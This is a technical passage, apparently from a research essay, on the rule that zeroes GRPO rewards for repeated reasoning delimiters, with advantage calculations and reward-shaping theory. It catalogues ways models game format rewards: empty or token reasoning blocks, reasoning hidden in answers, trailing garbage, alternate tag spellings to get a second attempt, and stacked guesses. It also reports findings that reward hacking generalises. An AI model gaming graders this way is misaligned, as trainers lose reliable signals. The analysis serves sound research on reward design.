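Lin and colleagues avoid the conflict because their model makes all its edits in a single call, so one reasoning block and one tool call are enough. *VisionThink* (2025), which lets a model call a tool to resize an image, gives 0.5 for format only if the response includes both the reasoning tags and the answer tags, as well as a valid tool call if it resizes an image. It states no limit on the number of tags.

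The pairing rule in *Pistis Technical Report* may have a similar purpose, since the report applies one format rule to all its tasks, including a search agent that may need to think between searches. But the pairing rule lacks the main protection of the zero-reward rule, because a model could still reopen its reasoning for a second attempt at the answer as long as its tags came in pairs.

Counting within each turn keeps the protection. A turn here is the text that the model generates between one tool result and the next.

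```
for each turn that the model generated:
    if count(‹think›, turn) ≠ 1 or count(‹/think›, turn) ≠ 1:
        return 0
    if the turn is not the last and has no valid tool call:
        return 0
grade the answer in the last turn
```

Under this version, a model may reopen its reasoning only after it has called a tool. The code must also exclude tool results from the count. Otherwise, a search might return a web page about reasoning models that contains ‹/think› several times, and the model would lose its reward for text it didn't write.

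## What does a zero do to the training signal?

The zero-reward rule multiplies the rest of the reward by 0 or 1. If *F* is the credit for layout and *C* the credit for a right answer, then

$$R = V \times (F + C)$$

where *V* is 0 if a delimiter repeats and 1 otherwise. In *Magistral*, leaving aside the small terms for length and language, *F* is 0.1 and *C* is 0.9 for a right answer. A factor like *V* is a gate, because no other credit counts unless the completion passes it.

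*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) applies a gate to a different fault. Its agents had to deliver files such as Word documents, but the grader checked only the text, so an agent could write plain text under a .docx name and still get partial credit. With the gate, a missing or malformed file scores 0. In training runs on one model, the reward collapsed after step 40 without the gate and rose steadily with it. This is good evidence that a gate can stop a model from exploiting a loose grader. The delimiter rule discards more information, though, because a right answer after an extra ‹/think› is still right, whereas a broken Word file is useless to its reader.

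Under GRPO, the effect of a zero depends on what the rest of the group scored.

### A group with right and wrong answers

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. Six completions are clean, three of them right and three wrong, and the other two are right but repeat a delimiter. The table shows their advantages under three rules, using *Magistral*'s scores for clean completions, which are 1.0 if right and 0.1 if wrong. In the middle column, a completion that repeats a delimiter loses only the 0.1 for format.

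| Completion | No rule | Repeat loses 0.1 | Zero-reward rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and right (3) | +0.77 | +0.87 | +1.29 |
| Right, with a repeat (2) | +0.77 | +0.63 | −0.90 |
| Clean and wrong (3) | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.68 |

These figures use the population standard deviation. The earlier example of eight attempts used the sample standard deviation, which would make each of these figures about 6% smaller.

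Without the rule, GRPO reinforces correct answers that repeat a delimiter as strongly as correct answers that don't. Removing only the format credit barely helps, because the answers with a repeat still score far above wrong answers and their advantage stays positive. A reward of zero makes their advantage negative, and GRPO then discourages them more strongly than wrong answers without a repeat.

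The rule also affects completions that never broke it. The two zeros lower the group's mean from 0.66 to 0.41. The clean wrong answers are then closer to the mean, so the pressure against them falls by almost half. This side effect disappears as repeats become rare.

If all eight answers in a group are right and only one repeats a delimiter, that answer's advantage is −2.65 whether it loses 0.1 or its whole reward, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that shrinks along with the penalty. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with two completions and two rewards of 0 or 1. Total scores of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct completion can get a negative advantage because of the other parts of its reward. A full zero therefore matters most in groups that mix right and wrong answers, where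 a smaller penalty would leave the repeaters above average.

The advantage of −0.90 applies to every token of a response that repeats a delimiter. If the model reasoned soundly for 5,000 tokens and wrote one ‹/think› too many, GRPO lowers the probability of all 5,000 along with the extra delimiter. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a solution whose only error is in the last step.

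Over many groups, the zero probably does less damage to good reasoning than it first appears. GRPO reinforces similar reasoning in correct completions without repeated delimiters, which partly offsets the penalty on that reasoning. The extra delimiter appears only in completions that receive zero, so the pressure against it accumulates. The offset is weaker if one style of reasoning tends to come with repeats. For example, a model that often reopens its reasoning to check an answer might learn to check less.

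Scoring each step separately would avoid the problem in principle, but it can take a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues estimated the value of each part of a solution by sampling continuations from it, and this sampling used 91% of all generated tokens. The model they trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO for the same number of updates, but 14.3 points less accurate when both used the same number of generated tokens. Most of the added computation went into finding out which steps were good, whereas a simple count shows where the extra delimiter is.

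### When the only right answers repeat a delimiter

On a harder problem, six of eight completions might be correctly formatted but wrong, and the other two right but with a repeated delimiter. Under *Magistral*'s scores, the wrong answers get 0.1 and the right ones get 0, which standard GRPO converts to advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. The update then makes the wrong answers more likely and the only right ones less likely.

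Reducing the format credit from 0.1 to 0.001 would not change these numbers. Wang (2026) proves this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* for groups in which every attempt fails. If a small extra reward is the main difference between the attempts, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its coefficient. Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents' final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation raised the success rate to that of agents trained without the bonus.

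Wang's case is more extreme than that of a repeated delimiter. His software normalized over up to 200 steps at once, which allowed advantages as high as 9, while the maximum in a group of eight completions is 2.65. His bonus also kept varying during training, whereas the format credit stops mattering once every completion is clean.

*Magistral* avoids most of this amplification by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the hard group, the wrong answers then get +0.025 and the right ones −0.075. Mistral then rescales the advantages over a whole minibatch, where differences between right and wrong answers probably account for most of the spread. The update still favors the wrong answers, but only weakly. Mistral also drops groups whose completions all score the same. It would keep this group, because 0 and 0.1 differ, and would train the model only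 on the formatting of its completions.

Leaving out the division can also keep a model from learning the format. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call tools, adding a format reward of 0 or 1 to a correctness reward between −3 and 3. After standard GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%. A gate would probably have prevented this, because the model could not have earned anything for correctness without the right format. Mistral compared ways of normalizing advantages and found no significant difference in accuracy or in how much completions grew in length, but the comparison didn't cover layout.

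Another option is to give clean wrong answers 0 as well, as the simplest version of the rule does. The hard group then provides no training signal, which is better than training the model to prefer wrong answers. In the first group of eight, however, the repeaters and the clean wrong answers both get −0.77, so the reward no longer distinguishes the two faults. *TruthRL* (2025), a method for training models to admit what they don't know, identifies the same problem with a reward of −1 for both a false answer and "I don't know".

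The effect of a zero depends on the stage of training. Early on, a model may get the format right so rarely that whole groups of completions score 0. Once most completions are correctly formatted, most groups with a right answer include a right answer in the correct format, and the rule works without separate credit for formatting.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model produced the required format in only 4.7% of its outputs on a tool-calling benchmark. If a gate passed the same share of outputs, and outputs were independent, about 68% of groups of eight would contain none that passed. Without format credit outside the gate, the model would learn nothing from these groups, not even the format. A version with 3 billion parameters started at 58%, so such groups would be extremely rare for it.

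*TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* handles uniform groups by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the advantages. The resulting update carries no information about delimiters or answers. Choosing better prompts is more promising. Singh and colleagues trained on problems that they predicted the model would solve about half the time, since the completions for such problems are less likely to form uniform groups. At an equal number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on one small model and 0.8 on another. Under a gate, the relevant rate is the share of completions that are both right and clean, because a problem that looks suitable by accuracy alone may still produce groups full of zeros.

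### Zero as a refuge

Some recipes subtract points for wrong answers or long completions. If these penalties push clean completions below 0, the model can raise its reward to 0 by repeating a delimiter. Suppose seven clean completions score −0.5 and one with a repeated delimiter scores 0. The mean is −0.4375, so the completion with the repeated delimiter is 0.4375 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of +2.65, the maximum for a group of eight. The advantage would be the same if the clean completions scored −0.01.

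More generally, suppose a right answer earns *a*, a wrong answer costs *b*, and the chance of being right is *p*. A deliberate repeat has the higher expected reward when

$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

For rewards of +1 and −1, the threshold is one half. *TIAR* (2026) derives this threshold for models that can say "I don't know" and receive 0.

Models can learn to take a zero reward to avoid a penalty, though no experiment discussed here shows one doing so by repeating delimiters. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong or unparseable answer got a penalty. Below a critical penalty, the model abstained on at most 3% of the test problems. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.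 On many of those problems, answering would probably have earned more.

This suggests that a model can overuse a way of avoiding penalties once it has learned it. *TruthRL* found a similar tendency with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. In groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, the share of abstentions rose consistently during training. In both experiments, though, abstaining was a recognized response, and the prompt in *Honesty Is a Race* offered it explicitly. Repeating a delimiter is harder to discover as a way of avoiding penalties, because a model would have to do it by accident before GRPO could reinforce the repetition.

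Repeating delimiters may also be hard to unlearn. If all eight completions repeat a delimiter, they all score 0, and there is no difference in reward to push the model back. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this "abstention trap" for models that learn to abstain.

The danger depends partly on where the programmer puts the gate. Suppose a recipe subtracts 0.02 per thousand tokens of reasoning. A wrong answer with no repeated delimiters and 8,000 tokens of reasoning then scores 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06. If the function returns 0 as soon as it finds a repeated delimiter, a response that repeats one avoids the penalty and scores higher. If the function subtracts the penalty after applying the gate, a response that repeats a delimiter and has the same amount of reasoning scores −0.16, which is lower than the clean wrong answer.

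None of the three recipes in the next table has this weakness for repeated delimiters.

| Recipe | Repeated delimiter | Clean wrong answer | Can the repeat score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | No, but it can tie at the length cap |
| Abdin and colleagues | −1.0 if it counts as a fault | −1.0 to −0.5 | No, but it ties with an almost empty wrong answer |
| *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* | −2.0 | −1.0 to −0.5 | No |

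*Magistral* narrowly avoids rewarding deliberate repeats, because its largest length penalty exactly cancels the 0.1 for format. If Mistral doubled that penalty, some correctly formatted wrong answers would score below 0. The other two recipes give wrong answers negative scores, but they score a repeated delimiter no higher than the worst wrong answer. Replacing Abdin and colleagues' −1.0 with a zero would let the model avoid negative scores by repeating a delimiter on purpose. A right answer earns up to 1.0 and a long wrong one scores −0.5, so a deliberate repeat would score better on average whenever the chance of being right was below one third.

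Their recipe does have a mild loophole of another kind. A completion without an end-of-sequence token scores −0.5, while a wrong answer after 1,000 tokens scores about −0.9. When the model is likely to be wrong, never finishing therefore scores better. But a wrong answer after at least 3,702 tokens also scores −0.5, so the model has no particular reason to run on forever.

### When closing early pays

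The rule does not affect a model that closes its reasoning early and never reopens it, so under a length penalty the model can still earn a higher reward by closing early.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each token in the reasoning block costs *c*. With full reasoning, the block has length *L*<sub>long</sub> and the chance of a right answer is *p*<sub>long</sub>. With early closing, they are *L*<sub>short</sub> and *p*<sub>short</sub>. The format credit is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison. Closing early has the higher expected reward when

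$$p_{\text{long}} - p_{\text{short}} < c\,(L_{\text{long}} - L_{\text{short}})$$

The left side is how much the extra reasoning raises the chance of a right answer, and the right side is the penalty for that reasoning. *V* doesn't appear because both completions contain each delimiter once.

The following example uses the same charge of 0.02 per thousand tokens, blocks of 8,000 and 1,000 tokens, and chances of 70% and 60%.

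| What the model does | Expected reward | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons fully inside the block | *p*<sub>long</sub> − *cL*<sub>long</sub> | 0.54 |
| Closes early and answers | *p*<sub>short</sub> − *cL*<sub>short</sub> | 0.58 |
| Closes early and reasons on outside the block | about *p*<sub>long</sub> − *cL*<sub>short</sub> | 0.68 |
| Does the same, then writes ‹/think› again | 0 before any length charge | 0 |

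Here the extra 7,000 tokens raise the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points but add a penalty of 0.14, so the model gets more reward by stopping early. It gets even more by continuing to reason outside the block, and the zero-reward rule prevents this only if the model writes a second delimiter. Penalizing the length of the whole completion, rather than just the reasoning block, would remove the advantage of moving the reasoning outside it, but the model would still get more reward by stopping early.

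A fixed penalty per token will probably reach this point eventually, because additional reasoning tends to help less and less. Mistral varied the weights of a trained model and found that average reward rose with the logarithm of average output length, for lengths between about 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. At that rate, going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raises reward as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000, but the second step incurs twice the penalty. The curve compares different versions of a model, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model stopped earlier on a given problem.

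A lower penalty should reduce early closing, but training doesn't always follow the inequality. Liu and colleagues gave reasoning models one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached nearly the maximum length reward in about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. On a larger model, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

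Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being easier to optimize. The cancellation Wang describes may also contribute. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and standard GRPO favors the shortest answer, however small the length penalty is. The same happens when all eight are right, although shortening the reasoning may then do no harm.

One remedy they tested is also a gate, but it works in the opposite direction. It gives the length reward, which is easy to earn, only if the answer is right, which is harder. The zero-reward rule instead withholds the reward for a right answer unless the layout, the easy part, is correct. This can force a model to learn the layout, but it adds no incentive to improve the answer.

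*TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* has an unusual length term, which rewards longer reasoning if the answer is right and penalizes it if the answer is wrong. For a fixed chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p + (2p - 1)\,F$$

where *F* rises from 0.5 for an empty reasoning block to 1 for a long one. If *p* is below one half, a longer block lowers the expected reward unless the reasoning improves the answer enough. For a model that guesses right 20% of the time with an empty block, full-length reasoning has to raise that to more than 30% before it pays. The penalty of −2 for a repeated tag has no influence on this choice.

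By contrast, Abdin and colleagues' reward penalizes short wrong answers most and right answers only when they are very long, so closing the reasoning block early rarely raises the reward. Wrong answers lengthened faster than right ones during training, which the researchers attribute to this design. The reward's length terms count the whole completion, so the model also gains nothing by moving its reasoning outside the block.

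### A theorem that does not cover the rule

Reinforcement learning has a well-known guarantee for some kinds of reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their answer was a reward of the form

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a*. Here *F* is the shaping reward, not the format credit. Φ is any function that assigns a value, called a potential, to each state, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and *γ* is usually 1.

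Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the theorem with a bicycle. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, one move forward and one back earn 1 point in total, so the rider can collect points forever without arriving. A real learning system from 1998 rode in circles for this reason. A potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal prevents this, because moving back loses the 3 points.

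When the shaping rewards are added up over a whole episode with *γ* equal to 1, the potentials in the middle cancel, leaving the potential of the final state minus that of the first. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the final potential can change which behavior is best, so it has to be 0. In the paper's example, one ending earns 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Unless the discount is very steep, the shaped reward is higher for the ending that earns nothing.

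This condition is very restrictive for completions. If the final potential is 0, the total shaping reward is minus the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every completion in a group. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so shaping of this kind, summed over each completion, would have no effect.

The zero-reward rule leaves the reward for a clean completion unchanged. When a completion repeats a delimiter, the rule subtracts 0.1 from the reward if the answer is wrong and 1.0 if it is right. The change in reward differs within a group, so the rule isn't potential-based and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

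Treating the penalty as the potential of the finished completion doesn't get around this, because any reward for a finished completion could be written that way, and the theorem would then imply that all of them are safe. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) similarly invokes the 1999 theorem for a bonus on the quality of reasoning, but the bonus for the final response is still there at the end. By Grześ's argument, such a bonus can change which completions are best.

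The rule is not necessarily harmful just because it falls outside the theorem. Ng and colleagues showed only that other kinds of shaping may change the best behaviour unless one assumes more about the task, and this rule is meant to change it. Without the rule, a model whose parser reads the last answer may do best by making a second attempt, whereas with it the model does best to check its work inside a single block. It can be just as accurate that way if it has enough room to reason and no length penalty discourages checking. However, the theorem doesn't rule out an unwanted change, in which the model repeats delimiters to get a zero instead of a negative score.

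*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) proposes a different safety condition. Before any format penalty, a correct response must earn at least a fixed positive amount, and an incorrect one must never earn more than 0. This keeps the reward for correctness intact, but a large enough format penalty can still push a correct response below an incorrect one. By design, the zero-reward rule does this whenever cleanly formatted wrong answers earn format credit.

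## How can a model obey the rule and still defeat its purpose?

A completion passes the zero-reward rule if no delimiter appears twice, regardless of the text between and after the delimiters, so a model can still take many shortcuts. Xie and colleagues listed seven that they saw while tightening the format reward for their logic puzzles. The table compares each one with a rule that requires every tag to appear exactly once and in the right order.

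| Shortcut | Does the rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| Answering directly, without reasoning | Only if the tags are missing, because an empty block passes |
| Reasoning inside the answer tags | No |
| Guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning | Only if the guesses have separate tags |
| Adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer | No, unless the code also forbids text outside the tags |
| Arranging a correct answer so that the parser can't extract it | No, but the answer then scores as missing |
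| Returning to the reasoning after giving an answer | Yes, if the model writes the tags again |
| Repeating the question, or writing "thinking process here" | No |

The badly arranged answer looks more like a mistake than a trick, because an answer that the parser couldn't extract scored −2, the lowest answer score. The other behaviors could all save the model some reasoning or give it an extra attempt. Xie and colleagues therefore also required the block to contain genuine reasoning and the conclusion to be easy to extract. They describe the resulting reward as nearly unhackable. But a regular expression checks only layout, so it can't distinguish genuine reasoning from filler.

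### An empty or token reasoning block

The simplest way past the rule is to close the reasoning block at once and never reopen it. For the sum of 5 and 4, such a completion could be:

```
‹think›‹/think›
The sum is \boxed{9}.
```

Models do this in practice. ShorterBetter's length penalty led one model to leave its reasoning block empty, and Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, saw reasoning disappear without a length penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark and to explain why. The model gained 3 points for a correct prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. The reasoning tags and the label "Answer:" each added half a point if present and subtracted half a point if missing.

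During direct reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO, the model stopped reasoning partway through training and kept collecting the format reward. The accuracy reward did little to reverse this, because reasoning hardly helped on this task. This model was right on 72.7% of test pairs, compared with 71.4% for a version that kept reasoning and 77.1% for one fine-tuned to output only the prediction.

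The first remedy was a penalty for responses under 600 characters, together with a stronger pull towards the original model. The model then repeated three or four sentences before each prediction. A minimum length is also only a check on format, so the 100-character minimum in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* could fail in the same way. *InftyThink+* uses no format reward at all, partly on the grounds that one may push training towards superficial template matching.

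Fine-tuning the model on reasoning examples before reinforcement learning worked better. Mule and colleagues used 170 examples based on explanations in published papers, and a larger set written by GPT-5. Models that started from either set kept producing coherent reasoning. But with another variant of GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the reasoning got shorter during training and often ended up as a superficial justification, such as that one idea was "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

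GRPO can reinforce an empty block only after the model produces one, and some models rarely do. *Think or Not?* (2025) describes an attempt to teach a model that works with images to skip needless reasoning, using only encouragement in the prompt. Across all training and test samples, the model skipped its reasoning twice on a set of geometry questions and never on a set of phone-navigation tasks.

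Earlier training can make empty blocks much more common. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies fine-tuning a reasoning model on data that contains answers but no reasoning. Engineers can fit such data to the model's format by putting an empty pair of reasoning tags before each answer, but ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the model to write the empty pair. The paper's remedy is to exclude the empty block from the training loss, so that the model learns the answer without learning to write the block. A model that had already learned to write empty blocks would satisfy the zero-reward rule from the first step of reinforcement learning.

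Rewarding the format of reasoning doesn't always produce filler. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an audit of a model that earned 3 points for writing at least three lines in its reasoning block, whether or not the answer was right. On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, the model wrote 6.1 lines on average, about twice the minimum. Correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). Padding with empty lines probably wouldn't produce this pattern, but the model could still have used subtler filler, such as arithmetic irrelevant to the answer.

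### Reasoning in the answer section

A model can also leave the block empty and do its reasoning afterwards:

```
‹think›‹/think›
5 and 4 make 8. Wait, counting up gives 6, 7, 8, 9. The sum is \boxed{9}.
```

This earns more reward if the training recipe penalizes reasoning inside the block or gives a bonus for omitting it, as AutoThink does. The zero-reward rule would have caught the AutoThink example that Gan and colleagues give, but only because the model wrote ‹/think› a second time.

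The bonus came from a reward with four values:

| How the completion counts | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Without reasoning, because it starts with ‹/think› | 2 | −1 |

Suppose the model reasons equally well on either side of the tag and is right with probability *p*. Its expected reward is *p* if it reasons inside the block. If it reasons outside, the expected reward is

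$$2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$$

which is higher whenever *p* is above one half. The model can collect the bonus on every question that it usually gets right, without giving up any reasoning.

Gan and colleagues trained a model on this reward alone and searched its supposedly direct answers for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suggest that a model is reasoning. The average probability of finding such words rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500.

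One remedy, Thinking-Based Non-Thinking, sets a separate length limit on direct answers for each question. The model answers the question several times, and the training code averages the length of the answer sections in the responses that used the reasoning block. Those sections should contain only a worked solution. The limit for direct answers is twice that average, or 1,000 tokens if no response used the block. A direct answer that exceeds the limit scores −2 even if it is right, so hiding long reasoning there always gets the lowest score.

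In one example, involving a continued fraction, the original model reasoned for 1,342 tokens and then wrote a 479-token solution. If all its responses were like this, the limit would be 958 tokens. That would be enough for the trained model's 579-token direct answer but not for the original model's reasoning.

A rival method, AdaptThink, uses one limit for all questions. A limit low enough to catch hidden reasoning on an easy question would also reject legitimate solutions to hard ones, and a higher limit would miss the hidden reasoning.

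With the per-question limit, the same search for reflection words gave 0%, 7.2% and 5.1% at the three steps. The next table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for methods applied to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Tokens per direct answer | Tokens per response overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none given | 12,736 | 37.0% |
| AutoThink, final stage | 2,570 | 6,352 | 40.0% |
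| AdaptThink, default setting | 2,281 | 5,104 | 36.1% |
| Thinkless | 402 | 8,373 | 36.1% |
| Thinking-Based Non-Thinking | 837 | 5,893 | 41.0% |

Thinkless had the shortest direct answers, but it first needed fine-tuning on about 2 million examples, about 50 times the number of problems used for reinforcement learning. Thinking-Based Non-Thinking used no such fine-tuning, and it cut the original model's output by 54% and raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut output by 52% and raised accuracy from 53.0% to 54.2%.

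These savings came mostly from shorter responses with reasoning, which averaged 6,736 tokens on the smaller model. Direct answers were rare on hard problems, making up 1.7% of the model's responses on the 2024 AIME, compared with 29.4% on the easier AMC 2023. So the limit seems to have worked partly by reducing how often the model received the bonus.

The method assumes that the answer section of an ordinary response contains no reasoning. If the model began to reason there too, the average would rise, and so would the limit. The reward does not directly penalize this, although raising the limit does not increase a response's own reward.

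### Removing the words or removing the reasoning

Some models have no reasoning block, so a rule against repeated delimiters can't detect reasoning that appears in their answers. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Mellum 2, a coding model with 12 billion parameters from the software company JetBrains. The model was released in a Thinking version that reasons before it answers and an Instruct version that should answer briefly. During an early reinforcement learning run, the Instruct version began to reason in its answers without any delimiters. One mathematics response contained the line "Wait, let me check online or think again."

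Kojic and colleagues responded with a penalty on words that tend to mark this kind of reasoning, such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The scoring code counts them in each correct response and multiplies the reward by a factor that falls in three steps as the count rises. The penalty applies only to tasks where such words don't belong in the answer. Near the end of training, the average mathematics response contained 7.3 of these words without the penalty and 0.6 with it.

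A model could achieve this by deleting the words and reasoning exactly as before. However, Kojic and colleagues also report that the count per 1,000 characters fell from 0.75 to 0.21. Dividing the count per response by this rate suggests that the average response shrank from about 9,700 characters to about 2,900. Deleting seven short words would save only a few dozen characters, so unless the two runs differed in some other way, the penalty also removed a lot of other text.

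Some of the reasoning probably remained. A response of 2,900 characters is about 500 words, enough for a worked solution. The Instruct version's average score on the 2025 and 2026 AIME also rose from 29.9% to 41.7% after reinforcement learning with the penalty in place. These figures are consistent with a model that reconsidered its work less often but still wrote out its solutions.

The word count alone is weak evidence either way. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 such words per response across 6,023 responses, more than a third of them "wait". It concluded that effective reasoning doesn't need them. Small spelling differences can also affect the result. Xie and colleagues found that responses containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher than those containing "reevaluate", a spelling their model almost never used.

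This is a bigger problem for Mellum 2 than for Thinking-Based Non-Thinking. Gan and colleagues penalized length and then counted words, so the count was a partly independent check. Kojic and colleagues counted the same kind of words they penalized, and a model can learn to avoid a list of words without changing anything else.

### Text after the answer

A model can reason properly, answer correctly and then fail to stop:

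```
‹think›I start with 5 and add 4, which gives 9.‹/think›
The sum is \boxed{9}. nine of the sum boxed 4 4 sum the of nine the the ...
```

A completion with extra text still passes the rule if that text contains no delimiter. Tang and colleagues saw garbled text of this kind under their looser format reward, Format A, but not under Format B, which also required the answer tags and the final end-of-sequence token. They adopted Format B for all stages of training.

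Format B added both answer tags and an end-of-sequence token, so the comparison can't show whether the tags alone would have been enough. Tang and colleagues credit the end-of-sequence token, which is plausible because a completion that runs until the length cap never produces one. A closing answer tag helps only if the code also checks that nothing follows it.

Nothing in Format A discouraged the extra text. If the answer was right, every garbled token received the completion's positive advantage. The loss in this training stage also summed over tokens without dividing by length, so long correct completions influenced the model more than short ones. Tang and colleagues saw a related effect when they raised the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Responses nearly doubled in length, but reward rose only marginally.

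Recipes without answer tags are more exposed to this problem. *Magistral*, for example, checks for a boxed answer somewhere after the reasoning block. No tag marks where the response should end, so a simple layout check can't separate a useful explanation from trailing garbage. The length penalty applies only near the maximum length, so it doesn't catch garbage in shorter responses.

### A delimiter in a different spelling

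A rule that counts the exact characters ‹/think› will miss other spellings of the same tag. None of the work discussed here reports a model exploiting this, but it is possible:

```
‹think›5 and 4 make 8.‹/think› The sum is 8.
Wait, counting up gives 6, 7, 8, 9.‹/THINK› The sum is 9.
```

A model can get around the rule by writing a second closing tag with different capitalization, followed by a second answer, in this case the correct one, 9. A case-sensitive count finds only one closing tag. If the parser ignores case and reads the text after the last closing tag, it finds only the 9 and gives full marks, so the model gets the second attempt that the rule was supposed to prevent. A case-sensitive parser would read everything after the first closing tag and find two answers. The unusual spelling therefore helps only if the count and the parser define a delimiter differently.

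A space inside the tag, a look-alike character or a backslash could have the same effect. The prompt printed in *Think or Not?* closes its blocks with `‹\think›` and `‹\answer›`, which may be a typesetting error. A model that copied this layout exactly would never write `‹/think›`. A rule requiring exactly one `‹/think›` would give it zero every time, while a rule that only forbids repeats would let it close its reasoning any number of times.

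A count of token IDs would also miss a tag spelled out in ordinary characters. Using the same code to count delimiters and split the completion would prevent such mismatches within the training software.

### Several answers inside one pair of tags

The rule also places no limit on the number of answers in the answer section:

```
‹think›The sum is either 8 or 9.‹/think›
‹answer›8, or possibly 9‹/answer›
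```

The closest observed case is the repeated guessing that Xie and colleagues listed, although they don't say whether the guesses shared one pair of tags. In their puzzles, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, so a puzzle with three people has only eight possible solutions. A model could list all eight and get full marks from a checker that accepted any match.

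Xie and colleagues required an extractable conclusion and gave the full answer score only for a complete match. Another option is to grade only the last answer, as *Magistral* does with boxed answers in mathematics. The model can still write several guesses, but the earlier ones don't improve its chances. A judge model, such as the one Tang and colleagues used for harder problems, is less predictable, because whether it accepts "8, or possibly 9" depends on the judge and its instructions.

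A model can also give a single answer in the wrong format for the task. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The prompts for GSM8K required "####" before the answer, while those for Hendrycks-Math, a harder set, required a box. In three runs, each with a different learned reward model, the trained model put its answers to both sets in boxes. Its GSM8K score fell from 32.0% to exactly 0% in all three runs, while its Hendrycks-Math score rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%.

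The model could probably still solve the easier problems. The same starting model reached 95.3% on GSM8K when trained with a rule-based reward that checked the final number. The learned reward models had apparently failed to penalize the wrong answer marker, and training then led the model to use that marker in every answer.

The reward models didn't use a delimiter rule, so this wasn't a case of a model gaming one. But a delimiter rule could miss the same fault. If it checks only the tags around the reasoning and the answer, a boxed GSM8K answer passes.

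Feng and colleagues propose a remedy called RLAR, which uses a language model to choose or write a suitable scoring tool for each question. For mathematics, the tool can be a program that extracts the answer from the required format. The model trained with RLAR scored 93.7% on GSM8K and 59.8% on Hendrycks-Math. Models trained with two of the three learned reward models scored higher on Hendrycks-Math, but only RLAR and the other rewards that handled both formats avoided the collapse on GSM8K.

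### Do small exploits spread to other behavior?

An empty reasoning block does little harm by itself. The trick would matter more if learning it made a model more likely to exploit flaws in other tasks or to misbehave in ways unrelated to reward.

The post *reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* gives some evidence, from several experimental settings, that reward hacking spreads from one task to another. It finds that optimizing for reward on certain datasets can be enough to cause this. In one sample, a model agrees with a claim because the person in the prompt has already said she agrees.

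Another post, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, describes 8,993 tasks, written by a language model, that differ in how much harm a successful hack would do. After fine-tuning on hacks with minor harm, a model successfully hacked far more of the tasks with serious harm. Human reviewers judged that 88% of the tasks designed to be hackable worked reliably, so faulty tasks are unlikely to explain the whole result.

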